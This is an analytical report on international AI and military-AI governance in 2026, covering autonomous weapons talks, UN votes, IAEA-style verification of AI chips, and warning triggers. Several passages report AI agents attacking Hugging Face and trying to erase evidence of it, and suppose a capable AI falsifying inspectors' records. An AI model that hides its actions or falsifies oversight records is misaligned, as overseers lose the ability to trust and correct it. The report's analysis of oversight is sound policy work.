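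The Tribune complains that the two powers have built "a private room for themselves" while other countries want shared rules. The arrangement does put those countries at a disadvantage. Canberra would not have learned about Medicare any sooner through a channel between Washington and Beijing. If an American agent disrupted a port in Vietnam, officials in Hanoi would have no emergency line of their own. The two powers could also agree on a definition that leaves out what matters most to others, such as a small theft from a government that has no team to investigate it.

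But earlier two-power agreements spread to other countries. France and Britain had their own hotlines to Moscow by 1967, and in the 1980s Britain, West Germany and others copied the agreement on incidents at sea. In 2014 more than twenty navies, including the American and Chinese ones, adopted a common code for unplanned encounters. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told the Associated Press that the AI notification mechanism sets a precedent other countries may follow, Sedensky reported.

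The naval code took 42 years, which is too long to wait for one on AI. Other governments could ask Washington now for the same warning it promises Beijing, that the US government will tell a country as soon as it knows an American company's AI agents have entered that country's systems. This would not require China's agreement or a new institution, but it would still depend on American companies telling their government in time.

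## International forums on military AI

Diplomats in Geneva were arguing about human control over weapons that can attack on their own in the same week that Trump and Xi discussed the subject in Shenzhen. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules. Russia, the United States and Israel did not, and because the Geneva talks run by consensus, the minority got much of what it wanted. The UN General Assembly, a series of summits called REAIM, and a declaration sponsored by the United States also deal with military AI, but none of them can bind a country against its will.

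### Four ways to attack a rocket launcher

After a person switches on an autonomous weapon, it selects a target and attacks it without anyone approving the strike. That person may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A decision-support system only analyses information and suggests options, such as a list of targets, for a person to decide on.

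Meaningful human control is a standard for judging how an army uses either kind of system. The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase into use in 2013, and governments have never agreed on a definition. Most versions require that someone understands how the system behaves, knows enough about the target and its surroundings to judge the attack, has time to refuse or stop it, and is accountable for the result.

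Suppose an army is hunting for a truck that fires rockets from a farming district.

| How the army attacks | Autonomous weapon? | Decision-support system? | Meaningful human control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software lists 200 suspicious trucks, and an officer approves each strike after 20 seconds | No | Yes | Hardly any |
| A pilot picks out the launcher on video, and the drone steers itself for the last kilometre because jamming has cut the radio link | Partly | No | Mostly, although the pilot can't call off the attack |
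| A drone searches the district for six hours and attacks any truck that looks like a launcher | Yes | No | No |
| The same drone searches one field for ten minutes, after an officer has checked that no civilians are there, and she can recall it | Yes | No | Yes |

Human approval can thus be nearly useless, and an autonomous weapon can be fairly well controlled without it. Some autonomous weapons don't use AI. Since about 1980, for example, warships have carried radar-guided guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, usually over open water.

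The first two rows resemble current practice. The Israeli army has used AI to compile target lists in Gaza, and both sides in Ukraine fly drones that AI steers on the final approach, according to Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026), which draws on The Guardian. In April 2024 an Israeli intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that he had spent about 20 seconds on each target the software suggested. The army replied that its analysts had to check every target independently. Careful checking is harder when there are many strikes. The Pentagon hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of its war in Iran, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which also draws on The Guardian.

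The Geneva talks cover only autonomous weapons. Even a complete ban on those would leave the category in the first row of the table legal. That category may be the most dangerous for civilians in a war where software can suggest targets faster than officers can examine them.

### The weapons convention

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons dates from 1980 and restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. It has 128 members, including major military powers such as the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. Any member can block a decision. This rule prevented a ban on anti-personnel mines in 1996 and led to the Ottawa process. Members last agreed on a new protocol in 2003, on unexploded munitions left behind after wars.

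According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons took up autonomous weapons in 2013 and held three informal meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016. In December 2016 they created a Group of Governmental Experts, which any member may attend. In 2021 a review conference failed to agree to open negotiations. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of private organisations, accused the United States and Russia of using the consensus rule to hold the majority hostage. In 2023 the members gave the group three more years to write "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

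Support for a treaty grew as the deadline approached. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, just over 40 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft at the start of the group's March 2026 session, and more than 70 were by the end of the week, mainly because a group of African states joined.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the agreed elements a few days later, in a session recorded in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript. Governments agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons, which was progress after ten years of discussion without one. They also agreed that humanitarian law applies to these weapons, that compliance requires human control and judgment, and that users must be able to understand a weapon's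 expected effects.

Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on cuts to the report in the final week, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The negotiators removed references to the design and development of weapons, to ethics, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Traceability means that investigators can reconstruct why a weapon attacked what it did. Without it, an army that has destroyed the wrong truck may be unable to say whether the software failed or the officer who launched the drone was careless, which makes a promise of accountability hard to keep.

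### The Review Conference of November 2026

The members met again in Geneva on 16 November to decide what to do with this text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reported that the United States had suggested a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument, while the Red Cross and campaigners wanted a treaty within a year.

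Delegates spent much of the week on procedure. Russia wanted to stop the European Union from condemning the war in Ukraine at the conference, and its objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings. States that had not joined the convention were shut out of the negotiations, and on the last day Egypt's delegates shouted at the conference president, according to Antena 3. The members did not review how governments were carrying out the existing protocols, which was supposed to be part of their job.

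Nations reached a compromise on autonomous weapons before dawn on Saturday, 21 November. The expert group has two years to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus and to recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Supporters of a treaty gained more on the timetable, which the American proposal would have stretched to five years, than on legal force. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse", as reported in Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

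The diplomat's description is fairer. Governments have moved from writing the elements of an instrument to writing the instrument itself, but Russia or any other member can block it in 2028, just as it could have in 2026. The word "elaborate" is also loose enough that each side can describe the outcome as it likes at home. Some newspapers announced the start of formal negotiations, while others announced more talks.

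Reports differ on how much the United States is to blame. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main obstacles and says that all three objected chiefly to a binding result. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russians had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the Americans had looked for wording that everyone could accept. Both accounts can be true, since a delegation can negotiate constructively and still refuse a binding result.

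The position of the large European states is also unclear. Antena 3 lists Britain, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, but also says that European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were open to one. The three may have been willing to accept a protocol without wanting to push for one. In October France had joined 50 countries that called human control over the use of force urgent, which a government can do without asking for a treaty.

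### Votes in the First Committee

The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which meets in New York, deals with disarmament. All 193 UN members sit on it, and it approves resolutions by majority, so no single country can block one. The full Assembly then votes on the resolutions, usually in December, but they are only recommendations.

Four resolutions on autonomous weapons have gone through the committee.

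| Year and stage of the vote | For | Against | Abstained | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, First Committee | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report on governments' views |
| 2024, General Assembly | 166 | 3 | 15 | A new forum for discussion at the UN |
| 2025, General Assembly | 164 | 6 | 7 | Completion of the expert group's text "with a view to future negotiation" |
| 2026, First Committee | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiation of an instrument |

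The 2023 figures come from the UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, the 2024 figures from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024), and the 2025 figures from the official record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Excélsior reported the vote of 29 October 2026.

The requests became steadily more demanding, and the majority hardly changed, but the group of opponents did. In 2026 the five opponents were the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. India, which had voted against the first resolution, was not among them. The United States supported the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 under President Biden but has voted against later ones under President Trump.

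China, Iran and Saudi Arabia abstained in 2026. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told Excélsior that China is deliberately ambiguous, supporting a binding instrument "when conditions have matured". A ban using China's own definition would restrict it little. In a 2022 paper, China proposed to ban weapons that, among other things, nobody could switch off after launch, which hardly any army would want.

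The Red Cross cites the 163 votes as a call that governments must now answer. The votes show that few governments oppose negotiation, but they are a poor guide to what would happen in Geneva. At least 35 of those governments are not members of the convention. By Human Rights Watch's count in September, only 76 states had said they were ready to start negotiating, and 70 of them were members. Those 70 make up 55% of the membership, which would be enough to win a majority vote but is not enough when decisions require consensus.

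A separate resolution covers military AI in general, including the decision-support systems that the Geneva talks leave out. The General Assembly adopted the latest confirmed version on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. The resolution only arranged for governments to exchange views in Geneva, which helps explain its wide support.

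Governments were much more divided over AI in nuclear command and control. Mexico and other countries proposed a resolution on it in 2025, according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025). The Assembly adopted it on the same day as the resolution on military AI, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It demands continued human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic voted against it.

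This looks strange because the United States, Britain and France had already promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The most likely explanation is that the text's demand about communications systems is broad enough that it could cover early warning and routine message traffic, where armed forces already use a lot of automation. Nuclear powers also dislike letting the Assembly set rules for their arsenals. Both counts are from 2025, so they predate the summer's incidents with AI agents and can't show whether those incidents changed any government's mind.

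### The REAIM summits and the American declaration

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) to discuss military AI as a whole without the convention's rules. Governments, companies and researchers attend, and each government decides at the end whether to endorse a text. Governments can also choose whether to endorse the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States wrote and for which it keeps the list of endorsing states.

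| Text | Date | Governments that endorsed it | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague | February 2023 | About 60, including the United States and China | Israel, which attended; Russia, which was not invited |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | About 60, including the United States | China |
| Principles agreed at A Coruña, Spain | February 2026 | 35 of the 85 that attended | The United States and China |
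| Political Declaration | February 2023, revised that November | 58 by late 2024 | China, Russia, India and Brazil |

Under these rules, any government can decline to endorse a text, but none can block it. The Hague text was vague enough that both the United States and China endorsed it. China did not endorse the Seoul text, which was more specific. At A Coruña, governments affirmed human responsibility for AI weapons and the need for testing, risk assessments and clear chains of command. This was no stricter than what American officials had accepted before, but the United States did not endorse it, probably more because of the change of government in Washington than because of the wording. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said the governments there faced a prisoner's dilemma, because each wanted limits but feared restricting itself while its adversaries stayed free.

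The Political Declaration is the most practical of the four texts. Governments that endorse it say they will review new systems for compliance with the law, put senior officials in charge of the riskiest uses, train operators, test systems throughout their working lives and make sure people can switch off a system that doesn't work as intended. These commitments cover target lists as well as drones. If the army in the example above had followed them, an experienced commander would at least have had to decide whether 20 seconds per truck was enough. But the declaration is a political commitment with no reporting, so outsiders can't tell which armies changed their procedures because of it. The first version also promised human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that passage when it revised the text, before most of the governments joined.

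### Is existing law enough?

International humanitarian law already requires armies to distinguish between civilians and combatants, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take feasible precautions. Everyone at the Geneva talks accepts that these rules apply to autonomous weapons, but they disagree on whether the rules give commanders enough guidance.

On 5 October 2023, Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, made the joint appeal that Computer Weekly reported. They asked governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, and The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported a renewed appeal this August. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict or control, and to allow the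 rest under restrictions. Cordula Droege, its head of international law, says that not every autonomous weapon needs to be banned, according to Qubit.

The legal argument is that proportionality and precaution are judgments about a particular attack. An officer who doesn't know where or when her drone will strike can't weigh the harm to whoever is there. The moral argument is that a machine should never choose to kill a person, even if it makes fewer mistakes than soldiers. The UN human rights office also worries that without a ban, armed groups and criminals will be able to get such weapons more easily. Austria fears that without agreed common rules, each government will interpret the law in its own way.

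Russia argued the opposite side in September. Its delegate said existing law fully applies, he saw no convincing arguments for preventive bans, and these weapons could reduce the harm of war. He accepted that people must keep control but wanted each state to choose how. The United States also resists a binding treaty. Its military policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the appropriate level can vary by weapon.

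This case has a stronger version than the one Russia made. A drone does not panic or take revenge, and it can wait for a clearer picture when a frightened soldier would fire. Ukraine's drone crews let software take over because Russian jamming cuts their radio links, so a rule requiring a live link to every drone would help whichever side jams better. Compliance would also be very difficult to verify, because an engineer can make a remotely piloted drone autonomous by changing its software, without changing how it looks.

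These are good arguments against a total ban, which the Red Cross does not propose. They are weaker against limits on where, for how long and against what an army may use such a weapon. Sending the six-hour drone into a crowded market is already illegal. Military lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether it may search a thinly populated district, and a treaty could settle the question. Russia's objection to preventive bans is also hard to reconcile with its own record, because it joined the convention's 1995 protocol against blinding lasers, which banned them before armies had put them into general use. But armies lost little by giving up those lasers, while autonomous drones are already useful in Ukraine. Nobody verifies an army's compliance with existing humanitarian law in advance either. Investigators work from evidence after an attack, which is why the deletion of traceability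 from the September report matters so much.

Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that the majority should be ready to leave the convention and negotiate elsewhere. A group of willing states could write a treaty among themselves, as one did on cluster munitions in 2008, or the General Assembly could adopt one by majority vote. After Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days. Either route could produce a treaty by 2028, but Russia, Israel and the United States would almost certainly not join it.

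### The part that leaders have played

Diplomats, ministers and campaigners have done nearly all of this work. The Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons is the best example of a leader doing what they could not. In September 2024 China declined to endorse the Seoul text, which included a passage on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. In November Xi affirmed the same principle in Lima. Officials had surely prepared the sentence, but they needed Xi to approve it. A bilateral statement allowed him to accept the principle without the rest of a text that other governments had written.

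The Shenzhen meeting had less effect. According to Antena 3, American delegates told the Geneva conference that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week, but the delegates still would not accept a binding treaty. Trump could have changed their instructions with a phone call if he had wanted a treaty, and President Putin could have done the same for the Russian delegation.

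The presidents and prime ministers who want stricter rules for AI have mostly avoided the subject of weapons. None of the three requests in the Call for Control concerns weapons, and the hosts at Bridgetown took military AI off the agenda. Pope Leo XIV, formally a head of state, has campaigned for binding rules more openly than most of these leaders. Guterres, who has no military under his command, has also done so, most recently in the Security Council three days after the Geneva talks ended.

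A leader who favours a treaty can act before 2028 by using the provisions that Russia and the United States helped to cut from the September report as purchasing rules. A prime minister could require any autonomous weapon the defence ministry buys to record why it selected each target, and any decision-support software to record how long an officer spent on each suggestion. If several armies adopted the same rule, manufacturers would have a reason to build in this record-keeping, and investigators could use the records after an attack.

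## Proposals for an international AI institution with powers of verification

A purchasing rule covers only what a government buys for its own army. To learn what a foreign laboratory is training, the government would need the laboratory's help or an inspector with the right to enter. The Call for Control asks UN members to explore an institution that Jonas Gahr Støre compared to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). That institution might one day supply such inspectors. Støre told the Norwegian newspaper VG that worries among AI companies' representatives had prompted the initiative, Anews reported.

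### Standards, inspections and emergency meetings

The signatories proposed that the institution set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. One body could do all three, or governments could split them among several. The text that the President of Finland published calls for governments to build on existing mechanisms.

A standard could specify, for example, how to test whether a model helps people make a biological weapon. Writing one requires experts and a procedure that governments trust, but laboratories would not have to admit foreign inspectors. The IAEA's safety standards for reactors are mostly advisory, and national regulators turn them into law.

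Verification needs people or equipment on site, with the permission of the state that controls the site. Governments are more likely to refuse this job than the other two. The signatories asked only for an institution able to "enable" verification, and a body that publishes test methods for national institutes would meet that description, though Støre's comparison suggests a stronger institution.

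An institution needs a trigger for convening states and someone with the authority to act on it. The World Health Organization (WHO) has both. Under rules in force since 2007, a government must notify the WHO within 24 hours once it judges that an outbreak may be an international emergency. The director-general can then declare an emergency even if the affected country objects. States don't have to follow the recommendations that come with the declaration, and the WHO has no right to search a country's hospitals.

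A government can accept some functions of an international AI institution and refuse others. For example, the United States could send an official to an emergency meeting about a model without letting a foreign inspector into OpenAI.

### From the Baruch Plan to the Additional Protocol

In June 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to a new UN commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

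Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban and destroy the weapons first and agree on controls afterwards. Moscow also insisted on keeping its veto. It expected a Western majority to run the authority, and it had its own bomb project to protect. The commission approved the American plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan stalled in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

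A strong AI authority would probably run into the same dispute over who goes first. China has far less computing power than the United States, and inspections that held both countries at their current levels would preserve the American lead. The United States would not want to slow its companies before it knew what China was hiding.

President Eisenhower proposed a much weaker agency in 1953, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and its statute came into force in July 1957. The IAEA would help countries use nuclear energy and check that they didn't use this help for military purposes. Its inspectors saw only what a state had placed under their supervision. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, considerably widened their work by requiring every member without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, known as safeguards, on all its nuclear material. This requirement didn't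 apply to the five recognised nuclear powers.

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at Tuwaitha, a site they had visited regularly. They had been checking the material that Iraq declared and had little power to look for anything else. In 1997 the IAEA's governing board approved a model Additional Protocol to close this gap. States that accept it must report on uranium mines, research and the manufacture of key equipment. They must also let inspectors into undeclared places at short notice, sometimes two hours, to take swabs that can reveal traces of uranium. About 140 states have brought an Additional Protocol into force. Joining is voluntary, and Iran applied the protocol for some years but stopped in 2021.

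The protocol came fifty-one years after Baruch's speech. Governments had to make a new agreement each time they strengthened the inspectors' powers, and they made the most useful one because the inspectors had missed something serious.

### Counting chips instead of kilograms

IAEA inspectors work like auditors. If a plant declares that it started the year with 100 kg of plutonium, received 20 kg and shipped 15 kg, it should now have 105 kg. The inspectors weigh containers, take samples and check the seals and cameras they left on their last visit. If they find 104 kg, they have to work out whether someone took the missing kilogram or the scales were slightly off.

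The IAEA aims to detect the loss of 8 kg of separated plutonium, roughly enough to make a bomb, within about a month. Its inspectors report to the director-general, who reports to a Board of Governors from 35 countries. If the Board finds that a state has broken its obligations, it informs the Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006.

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements replace the plutonium with the specialised chips that companies use to train large models.

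| Step | With nuclear material | With AI chips | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The state lists its material and sites | The state lists its data centres, chips and large training runs | Companies hold the information and treat much of it as a trade secret |
| Accounting | Inspectors compare stocks with receipts and shipments | Inspectors follow serial numbers from factory to data centre | A complete count doesn't show what the chips have computed |
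| Inspection | Inspectors weigh, sample, seal and film | Inspectors film the site, measure power and network traffic, and repeat parts of a training run | Someone can copy a finished model and take it away without moving a chip |
| Report to the Board | The Board judges whether the state broke its agreement | A similar board judges a training run | Governments have no agreed equivalent of the 8 kg |
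| Report to the Council | The Council can order sanctions | The same | The United States and China can veto them |

The second row is the most troublesome in practice. A country has few innocent uses for separated plutonium, so inspectors learn a lot just by finding some. AI chips, however, can serve a hospital and train a dangerous model on the same day, so an AI inspectorate would have to monitor how people use them. In doing so, it would see commercial and perhaps military secrets.

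The 8 kg figure is also based on physics and has hardly needed to change. Developers need less computation to reach a given ability as researchers find better methods, so a limit on computation for AI would need regular revision, and every revision would reopen the negotiation.

A political difference may be even harder to overcome. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, IAEA inspectors work mainly in countries that don't have nuclear weapons, but an AI inspectorate would have to start in the two strongest AI powers, the United States and China. The closer precedent is arms control between Washington and Moscow, in which each side let the other's officers count its missiles. Støre and many others who cite the IAEA leave out this difference.

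### What inspectors could check today

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for verifying AI agreements. It divides verification into three tasks: tracking new chips, monitoring chips at known sites, and finding data centres that a government has hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten work for the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on dangers to human survival, but their findings are not particularly encouraging for its campaign.

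New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced chips and does most of the specialised packaging. Three firms produce the fast memory these chips need, and ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced chip-making machines. Inspectors at a few factories could record every new chip and track it to a registered data centre. In the worst case, governments could stop production at these factories.

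Koopmanschap and Barten consider a combination of human inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic technically sufficient at known sites, partly because inspectors who remain suspicious could have the whole building switched off. This would stop a forbidden training run, but it is hard to imagine the US government letting foreign officials switch off an American company's main data centre, or the Chinese government allowing the same in China. They leave such legal and political obstacles out of their analysis. They also don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, although both governments would ask about that first.

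Hidden data centres are the weakest point in verification. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It located the buildings for only 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify the owners of most of the remaining chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

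Satellites can find a large data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on a fairly small building. In one set of satellite images, a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled equipment as a supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container.

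How much a small hidden site matters depends on the limit that governments choose. Four of the eight proposals would forbid training above a fixed number of calculations, which is 10²⁴ in one, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in two. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. A hidden site would therefore need roughly the following times to reach each limit.

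| Hidden chips | Visible to satellites if nobody conceals the site? | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | Probably not | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | Mostly | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Yes | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

Inspectors could ignore containers and concentrate on very large sites if the limit were 10²⁷, but they would have to check containers too if it were 10²⁴. Concealment makes inspection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide.

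Better training methods would also erode the safer-looking limit. Suppose the number of calculations needed to train a model with a given ability halves each year. After a little over three years, an ability that now takes 10²⁷ calculations would take 10²⁶, and a hidden site with 10,000 chips could do the work in ten months instead of eight years. New chips would shorten the time further. The 10 megawatt figure rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

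In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) recommend tracking chips because they consider it difficult to find rogue data centres. This is sound advice for chips not yet made, but it helps less with the millions already sold, many of which changed hands before anyone kept a register.

### What needs new hardware

Governments could begin some verification with the satellites, sales records, cameras and accountants they already have. An agreement requiring companies to declare large data centres could take effect within months of signature, but recruiting inspectors and deciding what they may see would probably take longer.

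It is harder for inspectors to check how companies use the chips without reading the companies' secrets. One method is to attach a separate device that measures a chip's power use and network traffic. Another is to build the check into the chip, so that the chip keeps a protected record of its work or stops without a valid licence. A third is for inspectors to rerun a small part of a declared training run and compare the results. Engineers have designed versions of all three, but a government that relies on one needs to know that a hostile state with physical possession of the hardware can't fool the check.

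Koopmanschap and Barten give no dates, but ordinary product cycles suggest a rough timeline. A new chip takes two or three years to go from design to mass production, and data centres often keep chips for about five years. If governments settled the requirements in early 2027, the first suitable chips might arrive in 2029 or 2030, and older chips without the new features would still be running in the early 2030s. Separate devices could come sooner because technicians can attach them to existing machines. Changes to the chips' internal software could come sooner still, but an owner with time and good engineers might undo them.

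These times assume that research starts before the agreement, so Scher and Thiergart list methods that need early work. They also warn that it may be very difficult to build mechanisms that resist a highly capable AI system. OpenAI's agents tried to erase evidence of their attack on Hugging Face, and a more skilled system might falsify the records that inspectors depend on. Simple physical measures would be less vulnerable, because even an agent that could change a log file couldn't easily hide that a 10 megawatt cooling plant is running.

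### Four alarms in one year

An institution that convenes states needs much less hardware than an inspectorate, but governments have to decide what would trigger a meeting. The events of 2026 allow a comparison of four possible triggers.

| Trigger | When it would have called states together | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A training run above 10²⁵ calculations | Before 2026, and again for nearly every new frontier model | Skills that developers add after training; dangerous models that need less computation |
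| An independent test: the UK institute's simulated network attack | April | Models that the testers never receive; an agent's willingness to attack unasked |
| A serious incident: the attack on Hugging Face | 16 July, when the victim announced it | Dangers that have done no harm yet; break-ins that nobody notices |
| A developer's declaration: OpenAI's "Critical" cyber level | 1 September | Developers that have no such levels or prefer to say nothing |

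A trigger based on training computation has the advantage that governments can set it before a model exists. But outside estimates suggest that OpenAI passed 10²⁵ operations with GPT-4, which it released in 2023. A threshold that low would have triggered so many meetings that ministers would have stopped coming long before the summer of 2026. Raising it to 10²⁷ would fix this, but developers rarely publish how much computation they use, so outsiders can't say with confidence whether or when anyone passed that threshold in 2026. Ministers also couldn't tell from the size of a training run which danger they were supposed to discuss.

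The independent test would have given the earliest specific warning. A model first completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a computer network in April. If that result had been an agreed trigger for a meeting, officials could have met three months before the attack on Hugging Face and asked developers how they isolate models during tests. They might not have asked, because the test measures whether a model can attack a network when told to. A simulation can also be easier to attack than a real network, where defenders respond. And the institute needs a company's cooperation to test a model before release.

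A serious incident gets attention, and nobody has to argue over whether the danger is hypothetical, but the damage has already happened. Hugging Face's announcement in July would have been enough to call a meeting, but the governments would not have known for the first few days whose agents were responsible. The Medicare breach in June would not have triggered a meeting at the time because the Australian government didn't know about it. Once it did, officials could reasonably have called the harm too small for an international meeting.

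OpenAI's declaration came last. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that its model GPT-6 Astra would reach the "Critical" level for cyber attacks, the highest in its own safety rules. It confirmed this on 1 September and began giving selected customers access on 3 September. A meeting called on 7 August would have had nearly four weeks before that release, and one called on 1 September would have had two days. If governments had chosen the next level down, "High", as the trigger, it would have been met in February, when OpenAI applied that level to another model as a precaution. The company decides what the levels mean and when a model has reached one. It would also have a reason to put off a declaration that led to a meeting of governments and perhaps a delay.

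Test results and serious incidents would work best together as triggers. A test result could bring in technical officials, with little disruption if it was a false alarm, while a serious incident would go straight to ministers. Governments would still need laws requiring companies to submit models for testing and report break-ins, because otherwise the companies would control whether either trigger was activated.

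### The network of AI institutes

Governments could build an AI institution on the work of two existing groups, though neither carries out inspections. One of them, the network of national AI institutes, has the technical skill. The European Commission and the governments of Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members have tested the same models together, including in several languages, to see why their results differ, which is a modest kind of standard-setting.

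Some members can access unreleased models because companies consent to it, but the companies could withdraw that consent. The American institute has also changed its emphasis since the network began. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". The Élysée text of the Paris Call lists verification among the subjects that urgently need "tangible and immediate results", but its signatories did not propose giving the institutes a right of inspection.

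China was not among the founders. If testers in London or Washington found that a Chinese model was dangerous, their finding would therefore carry little weight in Beijing, even if the testing was excellent.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Unlike the institutes, China's alternative has a treaty and a large membership outside the West. The Chinese government proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Brazil, Serbia and ten African countries among them. Iran joined in August. By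 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that António Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative President Xi proposed in 2023. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, who later also signed the Call for Control, said the organisation could become a leading institution for the future of AI.

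China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and the foreign ministry said that China was the first country to do so. Russia's government has since accepted it, Tatar-inform reported. It is less certain whether the agreement is in force. The Russian site Klerk.ru says it takes effect on 26 November, but gives the same date for Russia's own decree and may have confused the two. At the organisation's first meeting, held in Beijing before its Shanghai headquarters was fully running, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics and urged the members to take military AI seriously, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

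WAICO's main functions include harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software, according to RCC, a body of communications authorities from former Soviet states. The list does not include inspections, so WAICO does not look like an AI version of the IAEA. The Chinese foreign ministry said on 9 November that the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and training for countries in the Global South. That may be more useful to countries such as Laos than a debate about training thresholds, but it provides no way to check Chinese laboratories.

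The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* notes that no G7 or EU country joined WAICO at the July signing, but argues that it can shape how countries use AI without any formal authority. This is plausible for standards. A ministry that trains its staff with Chinese help and builds its services on Chinese open models will probably adopt the technical standards that come with them. But verification would require the American government to trust the inspectors, and it seems unlikely to trust an organisation based in Shanghai and set up on China's initiative.

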